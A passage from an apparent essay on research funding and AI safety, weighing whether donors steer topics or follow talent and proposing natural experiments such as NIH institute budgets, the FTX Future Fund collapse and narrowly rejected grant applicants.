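Funders sometimes pay for findings they might not like. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft supported one of Desai's co-authors on a critique of the industry's benchmarks, and Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported another. Omidyar Network, which had bought Anthropic shares, helped to fund Strauss and colleagues, who criticise Anthropic by name. These examples show that funders don't always suppress criticism, but we can't tell from them how often they do, because we only know about the studies that were published.

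### Do funders lead or follow?

Funders may simply back good ideas. If evaluations became more useful as models became more dangerous, a sensible donor would fund more of them, and grants and papers would rise together even if the donor didn't influence anyone's choice of topic. The paper counts, the grants dataset, the expert survey and the split between safety and ethics fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that money steers research.

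The order of events doesn't settle whether funding changed what was studied. The dataset counts grants to Redwood Research from 2021 onwards as money for AI control, which means keeping models from doing harm even if they try to. Redwood had set out its plan for that research by 2023, and papers on the subject became common later, so the money seems to have come first. But the donors may have chosen Redwood because they expected its staff to find something worthwhile, in which case they were following talent.

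To answer this, researchers need cases in which scientists gain or lose funding for reasons unrelated to their topic. The NIH's rules create some of these cases. Specialists in a branch of science score each application, but it then competes for money with others sent to the same disease institute, as Myers explains in an appendix. One application can therefore be funded while an equally good one is rejected, because the first went to an institute with more money.

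The FTX Future Fund's collapse cut off funding to its AI safety grantees for reasons unrelated to their research. If they later moved to topics that other donors preferred, while similar researchers with more secure funding did not, funding probably influenced their choice of topics.

Comparing people who won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would also help. In the $1 million funding round of 2026, for example, 58 applicants went without money although reviewers had endorsed them. The more of them who drop the topics they proposed for ones that are easier to fund, the more the funder's choice mattered. The winners may have been the most committed applicants, so the comparison would be fairer if the funder had drawn lots.
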